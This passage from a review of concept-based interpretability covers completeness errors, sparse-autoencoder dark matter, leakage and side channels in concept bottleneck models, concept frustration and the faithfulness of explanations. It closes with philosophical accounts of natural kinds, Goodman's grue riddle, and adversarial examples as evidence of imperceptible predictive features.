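The unmatched mass is an estimate from a sample. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate both the weights and the costs from the same documents, so the errors in the two are correlated. They get confidence intervals by resampling whole documents and repeating the full calculation. The same procedure would work for hospital notes, or for proteins if the researcher resamples groups of similar sequences together.

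### Whether the named concepts are enough to predict the output

Completeness is how well the model's output can be recovered from the named concepts alone. A vocabulary can leave many features unmatched and still be complete if those features repeat information that the named ones already carry. It can also be incomplete when few features are unmatched. In Yeh and colleagues' example with ten coin flips, leaving one flip unnamed means only 10% of the features are unmatched, but it eliminates completeness.

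In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) split a model f into a first part h, which turns an input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. An encoder computes the concept scores C(x) from the activations, and a decoder uses those scores to rebuild the activations. They define three errors, each a root mean squared difference over a set of inputs.

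- **Reconstruction error (RE)** is the difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones.
- **Fidelity error (FE)** is the difference between the model's output and the output that g produces from the rebuilt activations.
- **Model completeness error (MCE)** is the smallest difference from the model's output that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

The three are related as follows:

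MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and then applying g is one of the functions the MCE minimizes over, so the best function can't do worse. The second holds because g can magnify a change in the activations by at most a factor of L. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.3, the completeness error is at most 0.6. If the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, the completeness error is zero.

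The bound holds, but it is much larger than the actual fidelity error. Kůr and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with five ways of finding concepts and with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output. They also trained new functions to predict the output from the concept scores, but these reduced the error by at most about 9%. Researchers should therefore measure the fidelity error directly rather than rely on the bound.

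Their definition compares predictions with the model's own outputs. An earlier completeness score by Yeh and others used accuracy on the correct labels instead. The two measures differ when the model makes mistakes, because concepts that predict the correct labels may not explain the model's errors.

None of this tests whether the names are accurate. The completeness error depends only on the concept scores, so swapping the labels "toilet" and "bathtub" doesn't change it. The model's raw activations are also perfectly complete, though nobody has named them. Even a single score can be complete and badly misnamed. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and horses, and a concept called "furry" scores 0.1 for cats, 0.2 for dogs and 0.3 for horses. The score predicts the classifier's output perfectly, but calling it "furry" doesn't explain why. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning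 of the concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

One way to test the names is to replace the scores with labels from people who have seen only the inputs and the concept names. In the example, people would label all three animals as furry, and the labels would no longer predict the output. A large gap between how well the scores and the labels predict the output shows that the scores carry information the names do not convey, although errors in the human labels can also widen the gap.

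The bound also doesn't apply directly to concepts that a researcher picks from an ontology and locates with probes, because probes have no decoder. The researcher can still train a function to predict the model's output from the probes' scores, then measure that function's error on new inputs. This error is an upper estimate of the completeness error, since a better function might exist. It doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to predict from such a list of concepts.

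### What is missing before naming begins

An SAE does not rebuild a model's activations perfectly, and the part it misses, the reconstruction error, never becomes a feature that anyone could name. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They found that a linear function of the model's activations could predict about half of it, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE.

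The predictable part shrank as SAEs got larger, so it probably included features that smaller SAEs had not learned. In the middle layers, the rest stayed about the same size as SAEs of similar sparsity got wider. New SAEs trained on this part performed worse and produced features that were harder to interpret, but this part still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs may therefore recover some of what is missing, but these results give little reason to expect them to recover everything.

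In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, mostly exam questions. Their SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, and the remaining error was less linearly predictable. Both results suggest that the medical SAEs had learned more of the features that general-purpose SAEs miss. But exam questions share a vocabulary and a format, so the gain could be smaller on real hospital notes.

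They also measured the SAE's effect on the output with a score called loss recovered. It compares the model's loss with the SAE's rebuilt activations to its normal loss and to its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these three losses are 2.2, 2.0 and 10, the score is 1 − (2.2 − 2.0)/(10 − 2.0) = 97.5%. Even a poor SAE can score well, because replacing the activations with zeros is so damaging. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

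The variance an SAE leaves unexplained affects what an unmatched share means. Suppose an SAE explains 70% of the variance in a model's activations, and features with a matching term account for 80% of that. A researcher might report that 20% is unmatched, but the matched features cover only 56% of the total variance (0.7 × 0.8). Unmatched features cover another 14%, and the SAE does not capture the remaining 30%. This division assumes that the parts do not overlap. In Benson and colleagues' satellite SAE, only 2.7% of the variance was unexplained, so it would hardly change the result.

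A model may represent a concept even if the SAE has no matching feature. O'Neill and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Before concluding that a model does not represent a concept, a researcher should train a probe for it on the original activations. If the probe works on new data, the activations contain the information, even though the SAE has no single feature for it.

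## What happens when a model must reason through a fixed vocabulary

A missing concept matters more in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) than in an explanation of a finished model, because a CBM computes its answer from the named concepts. If the task requires a concept that isn't among them, the model can lose accuracy. Training can also push the missing information into the scores of the named concepts, which changes what those scores mean. Designers can also add a side channel, a group of unnamed units that carries the missing information to the answer without going through the named concepts.

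### Losing accuracy

A strict concept bottleneck model (CBM) gives the same answer to any two inputs with the same concept values. If no concept in its vocabulary distinguishes a crow from a raven, the model can't reliably tell them apart.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on two image datasets, one of 200 bird species and one of 50 kinds of animal. With the full concept lists, a simple linear classifier given the true concept values identifies every species correctly. They then cut the lists to 22 concepts for the birds and 9 for the animals.

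| Accuracy (%) | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without concepts | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Strict CBM (yes-or-no concepts) | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Marcou and colleagues' model with a side channel | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

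With the full lists, the strict CBM does about as well as the ordinary network. With the short lists, it falls 17 points behind on birds and 24 on animals. (The ordinary network uses no concepts, so its own drop on birds must come from some other difference between the runs.)

The two losses have different causes. For the animals, even the true values of the nine concepts give only 76%, so the missing concepts explain most of the loss. For the birds, the true values of the 22 concepts would still give 85%, so the CBM's 48% comes mainly from mistakes in predicting them. Each mistake probably matters more with a short list, because there are fewer other concepts to compensate for it.

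### Leaking through the named concepts

Many CBMs pass a score between 0 and 1 for each concept to the final step instead of a yes or no, and this score can carry more information than the concept's name implies. Suppose the only striped animals in a dataset are equal numbers of zebras and tigers, and no other concept on the list separates them. If the model gives both a "striped" score of 0.95, the final step can do no better than chance at separating them. If it gives zebras 0.95 and tigers 0.75, the final step can separate them using this score alone.

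Training favors the second solution. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With this loss, lowering the tigers' score raises the average concept loss on striped animals from 0.05 to 0.17, but the loss on the animal's name can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost 0. If the two losses count equally, the total is much lower. Both scores still round to "striped", so the measured concept accuracy doesn't change.

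Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains more information than the concept's true value would. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms: task leakage, where the extra information is about the answer, and leakage between concepts, where it is about another concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of each form and finds that both measures strongly predict how a model behaves when users correct its concepts.

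Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled task leakage can help when the concepts are incomplete, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage more strongly, arguing that concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete and that few people will use a model that loses a lot of accuracy to avoid leakage.

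Designers can prevent most leakage by training the final step separately on true concept labels, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. This causes the accuracy loss described above. A CBM with 22 bird concepts that Espinosa Zarlenga trained this way reached 47.6% accuracy.

### Carrying the information in a side channel

A side channel gives the final step extra numbers that the model computes from the input and that have no assigned meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 such numbers to the 22 bird concepts, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 73.3%. The named concepts can keep their meaning in this design, but they may no longer explain the answer. In the extreme case, one of the extra numbers encodes the answer and the final step does not use the concepts.

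Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run it once normally and once with the side channel replaced by values that do not depend on the input. Their score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. A score of 60% means that cutting the channel changes four predictions in ten. If the researcher has 1,000 test cases, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. (They give 2 points for this example, but their formula gives 4.)

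Some of the agreement can be due to chance. If both versions of a model label 80% of faces "young", they will agree on 68% of faces even if their predictions are otherwise unrelated. Reporting the chance level alongside the score is therefore useful.

A model can rely heavily on a side channel even when no concept is missing. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can compute it. If the final step is linear, the side channel has to supply combinations such as "the first without the second". Debot and Marra tested models that add two handwritten digits, with the digits themselves as the concepts. Models with a linear final step were accurate only when they relied on the side channel.

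Models also use side channels unnecessarily. On the same digit task, models with a neural network as the final step could have worked from the concepts alone, but those trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the channel. Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty for disagreement between the two versions of the model. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, a user might have thought the vocabulary was much less adequate than it was.

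### Whether correcting a concept still works

One reason to use a CBM is that a user who notices a wrong concept can correct it and get a better answer. With leakage, the correction can make the answer wrong instead. In the striped-animal example, a user who sees a tiger with a "striped" score of 0.75 might raise it to 1, and the model would then call the tiger a zebra.

When a model has a side channel, correcting a concept may have no effect. Marcou and colleagues tested this on the bird dataset with 22 concepts. Accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts when the side channel had 20 units, but barely changed when it had 500.

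To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error when every concept is set to its true value. Using the concepts in the final step then lowers the loss. With this term, both versions of Marcou and colleagues' model responded strongly to corrections. The term can also give meaning to units that had none. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without training it to predict any concepts, but set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values when computing the extra term. Afterwards, the neurons' own activations detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance.

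Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model trained this way uses the concepts much as a strict CBM does. For each bird species, the five largest weights in the model with 500 unnamed units included on average 4.3 of the five largest in the strict CBM. Two strict CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5. This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts similarly to a strict CBM, but it reveals little about the other weights. Hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can add up, and the 26-point gain in accuracy shows that these units often change the answer.

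In most models with a side channel, correcting a concept leaves the unnamed units unchanged, even if they contain related information. Marcou and colleagues instead model the concepts and unnamed units together as a multivariate Gaussian distribution, so correcting one concept also updates the other concepts and the unnamed units. Suppose a concept and an unnamed unit each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If the user raises the concept's value by 2, the expected value of the unnamed unit rises by 1.2. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, this model exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the linear classifier that had only the true concepts. The update depends on the learned covariance and has little effect if that covariance is close to zero.

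Users rarely correct every concept, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they correct only some. The final step may have learned to compensate for the model's usual mistakes. Suppose an unnamed unit signals that a picture is blurred, and the model usually misses stripes in blurred pictures. Whenever this unit is active, the final step may learn to treat "no stripes" as "stripes" and "stripes" as "no stripes". A user who then corrects "no stripes" to "stripes" makes the answer worse.

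Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. The unnamed part should hold all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept should be in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions are not enough by constructing cases that meet the second exactly and come as close as desired to the first, but in which corrections still do arbitrarily large harm.

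They then trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was higher at some point than with no corrections. A second extra loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

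These percentages count even a tiny rise in average error as harmful, so the size of the rise is more informative. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 with the first extra loss alone and 0.0004 with both, while correcting everything in a model with neither loss raised the error by 0.0198. Harm was generally greater when the concept set left more of the task unexplained. Marcou and colleagues report only how average accuracy changes as they correct more concepts, so their results do not show whether particular orders of correction temporarily harm their model.

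### When a missing concept makes the known ones conflict

A side channel can restore accuracy without revealing what the vocabulary lacks. Parisini and colleagues use the relations between known concepts to look for evidence of a missing one. They call the problem concept frustration, a term borrowed from physics, where a system is frustrated if its parts cannot satisfy all their pairwise relations at once.

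In one example, a person who believes that the Earth is flat describes locations by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, a traveller who moves down towards the centre gets closer to both poles. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the person adds a third, depth.

To detect such a conflict, Parisini and colleagues compare three directions in a model's activations. Two are the directions that a CBM has learned for known concepts, and the third is an SAE feature. The three are frustrated if

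sign of s(A, B) ≠ sign of s(A, D) × s(B, D)

where A and B are the known concepts, D is the SAE feature and s is a similarity between −1 and 1. In the polar example, all three similarities should be negative. The product on the right is then positive, while the similarity between the two distances is negative, so the triplet is frustrated.

The ordinary similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Parisini and colleagues use one that counts only what matters for the task. They train an ordinary classifier on the same activations and calculate how much a small step along each direction would change its score for each input. If these effects are e(A) and e(B), and p is the classifier's predicted probability, then

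s(A, B) = Σ p(1 − p) e(A) e(B) / √(Σ p(1 − p) e(A)² × Σ p(1 − p) e(B)²)

Each sum runs over inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where the classifier is unsure. Two directions are similar if they push its decision the same way on the same inputs. Any part of a direction that doesn't affect the decision adds nothing to the sums.

For each pair of known concepts A and B, the frustration score is the absolute value of s(A, D) × s(B, D), where s is similarity and D is the SAE feature that conflicts most with the pair. If no feature conflicts with the pair, the score is zero. For example, if A and B have a similarity of 0.5, and D has similarities of 0.5 with A and −0.4 with B, the score is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

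In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, a model had to judge from a coded signal whether a buried treasure was near a fixed point. The overall score averaged 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Ordinary cosine similarity did not distinguish the two worlds. The flat Earth's score is well above zero even though depth there is unrelated to the two distances. This is expected because the method searches 60 SAE features for the worst conflict and will often find one by chance. A single score therefore means little without a comparison case.

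The score also depends on the classifier being nonlinear. In a linear classifier, a step along a given direction has the same effect on every input. Every similarity is then 1 or −1, and the signs are always consistent with one another, so no triplet can be frustrated.

### How a hidden concept changes accuracy

Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that any classifier can reach from the known concepts alone. They assume that the concepts follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and that the answer is yes when a weighted sum of all the concepts, plus some noise, is above zero. The best accuracy is then

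½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The four terms are as follows.

- **T₁** is the signal in the known concepts themselves.
- **T₂** is the cross term. It is positive if the hidden concepts tend to push the answer the same way as the known ones, and negative if they tend to push against them.
- **T₃** is the part of the hidden signal that a classifier can predict from the known concepts. It is never negative.
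- **T₄** is the part of the hidden signal that the known concepts do not predict at all.

The formula comes from splitting the weighted sum into the part that the known concepts predict and an independent remainder. The classifier is right whenever the remainder does not change the sign of the sum. The fraction divides the variance of the predictable part by the variance of the remainder.

The simplest case has one known concept and one hidden concept, each with a weight of 1, and no noise. The known concept has a variance of 1, and so does the part of the hidden concept that the known one does not predict.

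| Covariance of the two concepts | T₁ | 2T₂ | T₃ | T₄ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 |

If the hidden concept's total variance is 1 instead, the accuracies are 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. When the covariance is negative, a high value of the known concept usually comes with a low value of the hidden one, so the two partly cancel out.

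Frustration needs at least two known concepts, so this example uses two, A and B, to show only the effect of the cross term. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is +0.5. A hidden concept has a weight of 1 and a covariance of +0.5 with A. Its covariance with B is +0.5 in the consistent case and −0.5 in the frustrated case. If T₄ is again 1 and there is no noise, the formula gives these accuracies.

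| Weights of A and B in the task | Consistent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With the same concepts, frustration lowers the best possible accuracy for one task and raises it for the other. By this formula, a frustrated vocabulary isn't necessarily worse for prediction.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

Parisini and colleagues generated 600 synthetic datasets in which the hidden concepts were unrelated to the known concepts, consistent with them, or frustrated. The table shows the averages for the trained models.

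| | Unrelated | Consistent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM accuracy | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| Ordinary network accuracy | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Mean squared error of the predicted concepts | 2.1 | 40.9 | 63.7 |
| Frustration score | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.037 |

The CBMs did worst in the frustrated setting. The ordinary networks did about equally well in all three settings, so the frustrated tasks were no harder in themselves. But most of the fall in CBM accuracy had already occurred in the consistent setting. The frustration score was also higher in the consistent setting than in the unrelated one, so a raised score is not specific to frustration.

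The accuracy formula does not explain the difference between the consistent and frustrated settings either. T₁ and T₄ were the same in both by design, and T₂ did not differ significantly (p = 0.742). T₃ was typically higher under frustration, which should have raised accuracy. Accuracy was probably lower because of how the CBMs learned, since their errors in predicting the known concepts were also larger. The frustration score shows a similar gap between theory and measurement. The answer in these datasets depends on a weighted sum, so an ideal classifier would have a linear boundary and a score of zero. The measured scores must therefore come from differences between the trained networks and the ideal classifier.

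Parisini and colleagues ran two tests on real data, each using three concepts they knew to be frustrated. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but both rose with intensity. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 pictures, using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one CBM on the first two concepts and another on all three, then measured the frustration between the first two.

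| | Two concepts | Three concepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: frustration score | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0488 |
| Sarcasm: accuracy | 0.728 | 0.805 | 0.058 |
| Gulls and terns: frustration score | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.0488 |
| Gulls and terns: accuracy | 0.639 | 0.755 | 0.097 |

Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison uses ten rounds of cross-validation, and any two rounds share most of their training data, so the results are not independent. A p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, may therefore overstate the evidence. The gains in accuracy are large but not statistically significant.

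Parisini and colleagues also chose the missing concept in advance, so their tests show that the score can fall when a known gap is filled, but not that the method can find an unknown one. A useful control would add a third concept consistent with the other two. If the score fell just as much, the drop might be due simply to the model having one more concept.

### Explaining a model that is already trained

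An incomplete vocabulary may make the explanation of an existing model unfaithful, but it cannot make the model less accurate, since the explanation does not change the model. An explanation is unfaithful when the model's output does not follow from the concepts and weights that the user sees. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) and concluded that none was faithful.

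These methods find their own concepts in a model's activations and give each one an importance score. Kumar and Ahuja multiply each concept's activation by its importance, add up the results for each possible answer, and compare the totals with the model's output. They use this sum because it is roughly what a person would do when reading the explanation. Their main error measure is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

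On a classifier of everyday objects, the errors ranged from 0.195 for an SAE to 0.932 for the CDISCO method. Another method, ICE, matched the model's top answer on 98.9% of pictures but still had an error of 0.628. This can happen if the model assigns 98% to an answer and the explanation assigns it only 35%. On a model that estimates people's ages, the SAE's explanations were off by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6.

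Earlier tests had missed these failures. One common test deletes the most important concepts and measures how much the prediction worsens. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others, and that deletion can produce activations the model never encounters, so its output on them means little. The same objection applies to the deletion scores that Akash and colleagues reported for their named directions.

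Other tests train an extra network to recover the model's output from the concepts, as an early completeness score did. Kumar and Ahuja gave one such test an explanation with random concepts and importances. The extra network still reproduced the model's top answer 97.6% of the time, so the match came mostly from the network rather than the explanation. A different test gave a perfect score to an explanation with the right concepts but random importances, because it never used the importances. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure scored both random explanations worse than a perfect one.

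The study covers only a model's final layer. Under its strict standard, an explanation can fail because its concepts lack information, but also because a simple sum cannot use the information they contain. None of the seven methods had to choose concepts from a fixed human list, so the results do not measure the harm done by a missing term. They do show that an explanation can be unfaithful even when its concepts do not have to come from a fixed list.

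When Kumar and Ahuja allowed more concepts, only two methods, MCD and HU-MCD, improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. These two methods and ICE can account for the model's full output only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation and does not appear in the explanation. The remainder has the same role as the side channel in a CBM, but the user cannot see how much of the answer depends on it.

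## Natural kinds: is there a correct vocabulary to match?

When a feature fits no term, either the model or the vocabulary may need to change. Deciding which can be easy when people already know the subject well. The vocabulary should change if one of its groups is arbitrary, like "vehicles 2" in Boggust and colleagues' study. If a classifier groups whales with sharks because they look alike, a zoologist will want to change the model. But for a protein feature that no biologist has described, a researcher needs a more general idea of what makes one way of grouping things better than another.

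Philosophers discuss this question under the heading of natural kinds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, a natural kind reflects something about the world, not only the interests of the people classifying, and supports many inferences about its members. The category "footwear under $100" reflects only a shopper's budget. But all gold has the same atomic structure, so a chemist who identifies a sample as gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury and resist most acids.

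Monists believe there is only one correct way to divide the world into kinds. Many also hold that two natural kinds can overlap only if one contains the other. If they are right, a feature narrower or broader than a natural kind may also pick out a natural kind, but a feature that only partly overlaps one cannot. Pluralists allow kinds to cut across each other. A biologist can group organisms by ancestry to study evolution, or group worms, fungi and some bacteria because they feed on decaying matter to study an ecosystem. For a pluralist, partial overlap between a feature and a human term does not count against either.

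### Five accounts of natural kinds

Essentialists hold that all members of a kind, and nothing else, share an internal property that explains their other common properties. For example, every lithium atom has three protons, and its atomic structure explains how it reacts with other substances.

Biology fits this account badly. Members of a species vary, and evolution can change any trait they share. Proteins are a problem too, because biologists usually classify them by function rather than structure. The beta-helix motif that ESM-2's feature f/8386 detects is a single structure found in proteins with different functions, so its status as a kind depends on whether structure or function matters. Some essentialists respond by limiting natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry. But then hardly any biomedical term names a natural kind, and essentialism can't help a researcher choose between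 a biomedical term and a feature.

Richard Boyd proposed a looser account for such cases. Slater (2014) explains in *Natural Kindness* that Boyd defines a kind by a cluster of properties that often occur together and by the mechanisms that keep them together. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster, and no single property in it is essential. Liver cells, for example, share many typical properties, which processes in the body maintain. Many diseases seem to fit this pattern too, since patients with the same disease share many symptoms but rarely all of them. A feature with no term would deserve one if its cases shared such a cluster and biologists could find the mechanism behind it.

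Slater doubts that mechanisms can account for kinds. Separate processes maintain the liver cells in two people. To put both people's cells in one kind, Boyd has to say that these processes are the same kind of mechanism, which already requires an account of kinds. Mechanisms can also fail, as a thermostat does when it loses power. And some clusters of properties seem to be stable without a mechanism. For example, two species of fruit fly that do not interbreed are nearly identical, perhaps because nothing has changed them much since they separated.

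Slater therefore drops the mechanism and keeps the stability. In a stable property cluster, having some of the properties makes it probable that a thing has the others:

some of the properties ⇒ most of the cluster

On Slater's account, properties form a stable cluster when a thing that has some of them is very likely to have the rest. This has to hold for many different selections of the properties and under the changes in circumstances that matter to the science concerned. Suppose that patients with any three of five symptoms nearly always have the other two. The symptoms form a stable cluster even if each patient recovers within a week, because Slater requires the symptoms to occur together, not to last. Slater accepts that different sciences can set different standards, so a pattern that disappears at other hospitals is not stable enough for general medicine but may be stable enough for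 planning at the first hospital.

John Dupré's promiscuous realism is more permissive. It holds that things resemble each other in many real ways, none of them privileged, and that people's interests determine which resemblances matter. When Dupré proposed this view in 1981, botanists still put onions and garlic in the lily family, but gardeners and cooks did not call them lilies. Dupré considered both classifications legitimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this view to schizophrenia. Researchers who want to treat it may group symptoms differently from those looking for its genetic causes, and neither grouping has to be wrong. The usual objection is that almost anything then counts as a natural kind. Left-handed people share a real property, and the category is useful to a maker of scissors, but it supports few other inferences. A promiscuous realist can still rank categories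 by how much we can infer from them, and for a model's features this ranking matters more than whether a category counts as natural.

*Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) questions whether scientists could ever know that they had found nature's own categories. Scientists choose categories that help with the predictions and explanations they care about. A scientist with coarser interests would choose coarser categories and be just as successful by their own standards, so success does not show that either set of categories is nature's own.

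Franklin-Hall instead defines natural kinds as categories that serve both actual scientists and a wide range of possible inquirers with somewhat different aims and abilities. "Neuron" is a good candidate. Neurons differ in many ways, but they all respond to chemical signals by releasing more of them, so people who study very different behaviours all need the category. The account does not specify exactly how different the other inquirers may be. It does imply that usefulness for a single task is weak evidence that a feature is a natural kind. Finding the feature in several models is stronger evidence only if the models differ in relevant ways.

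A researcher would look for different things under each of the five accounts. In the earlier hospital example, feature 301 matched no diagnosis or symptom and seemed to respond to notes whose writer doubted a diagnosis.

| Account | What would make these notes a natural kind |
|---|---|
| Essentialism | An internal property that all of them share and no other notes have, which is very unlikely |
| Boyd | A common process, such as unusual illnesses that lead doctors to express doubt, order more tests and change the diagnosis |
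| Slater | Doubt, extra tests and changed diagnoses that reliably predict one another, also at other hospitals, whatever the reason |
| Dupré | A real similarity between the notes that serves some purpose, such as checking the quality of diagnosis |
| Franklin-Hall | Usefulness to researchers with different aims, such as epidemiologists, psychologists and linguists |

### Why past data cannot choose the vocabulary

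Fit to the data is not enough to decide which terms to use, as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows. Call an object grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about emeralds first observed after 2050.

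The same problem arises with labels for features. Suppose a dataset of notes ends in 2026, and a feature fires on exactly the notes that mention diabetes. The labels "diabetes" and "diabetes in notes written before 2030, asthma in later ones" both have a precision and recall of 1. No score calculated from this dataset can distinguish them, and holding out some of the notes as a test set doesn't help.

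Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word suspect, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before 2050 and green if observed later. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen if observed later, so their definition of "green" would mention a date.

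Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it successfully for a long time. W. V. Quine added that natural selection shaped people's sense of which things are similar, because noticing the right similarities helped their ancestors survive.

Neither entrenchment nor evolution is much help with a model's features. Entrenchment favours the terms an ontology already contains. Evolution gives little reason to trust intuitions about proteins or gene activity, because our ancestors could not see them.

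Ordinary confusions between labels are easier to resolve, because a researcher can look for cases where only one of the labels applies. With grue, those cases lie in the future, and whenever one version fails, another with a later date still fits. A researcher therefore always needs some reason besides fit, usually background knowledge. For example, nothing known about emeralds suggests that their colour depends on when somebody first sees them. That knowledge comes from earlier inductions, so it does not solve Goodman's riddle, but it is a practical reason to prefer labels whose success has a known cause.

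### Predictive features that people cannot perceive

Human ideas of similarity may also leave out useful categories. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that neural networks detect some of them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In one case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

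An image made to fool one network often fools others trained on different data, and they often give it the same wrong label. Researchers first suspected that the network had memorised noise in its training data, but that would not explain these shared errors.

Buckner relies mainly on two experiments by Ilyas and colleagues from 2019. In the first, they altered pictures so that a trained network mislabelled them, then trained a second network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. For example, a picture that looked like a cat to a person might be labelled "dog". A person would have considered every label in this training set wrong, yet the second network reliably labelled ordinary pictures correctly. It must have learned from the imperceptible changes, and similar patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of dogs.

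The second experiment used a network trained to resist such attacks to build a dataset without these patterns. Networks trained on this dataset were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The patterns that made networks vulnerable had therefore also helped them classify ordinary pictures.

Wallace objected that the wrong labels came from the first network, so the second might just have picked up what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that the altered pictures could pass on only what the first network had learned about the imperceptible patterns. This reply seems right, but the experiments show only that the patterns help to predict labels, not whether the patterns belong to dogs or come from the way people photograph dogs and store the pictures.

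Buckner adds that some of these patterns may be artefacts of the network's own processing. An artefact in this sense arises regularly from the interaction between an instrument and the world. It is neither noise nor a property of the thing observed, and it can be useful. One example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When an analyst adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the approximation overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it.

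In a heart recording, the overshoot could help a doctor find the timing of each beat, but it would mislead an engineer who needed the exact voltage to set a pacemaker. Whether to use an artefact therefore depends on the purpose and on knowing where it comes from. This also applies to an SAE feature, which could predict a disease reliably and still be partly a product of how the SAE divides up the model's activations.

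Buckner recommends looking for artefacts by applying many different methods to the same data and giving more weight to features that keep appearing. This works only if the methods do not share the same flaw. For example, every approximation by smooth waves overshoots at a jump, so comparing a hundred of them would not reveal that the overshoot is an artefact.

Buckner also speculates that protein-folding networks may depend on patterns that are spread across the whole protein and that people cannot grasp. If so, biologists could get accurate predictions without the feeling of understanding that many people expect from an explanation. Buckner considers this plausible, but the experiments used pictures, not proteins.

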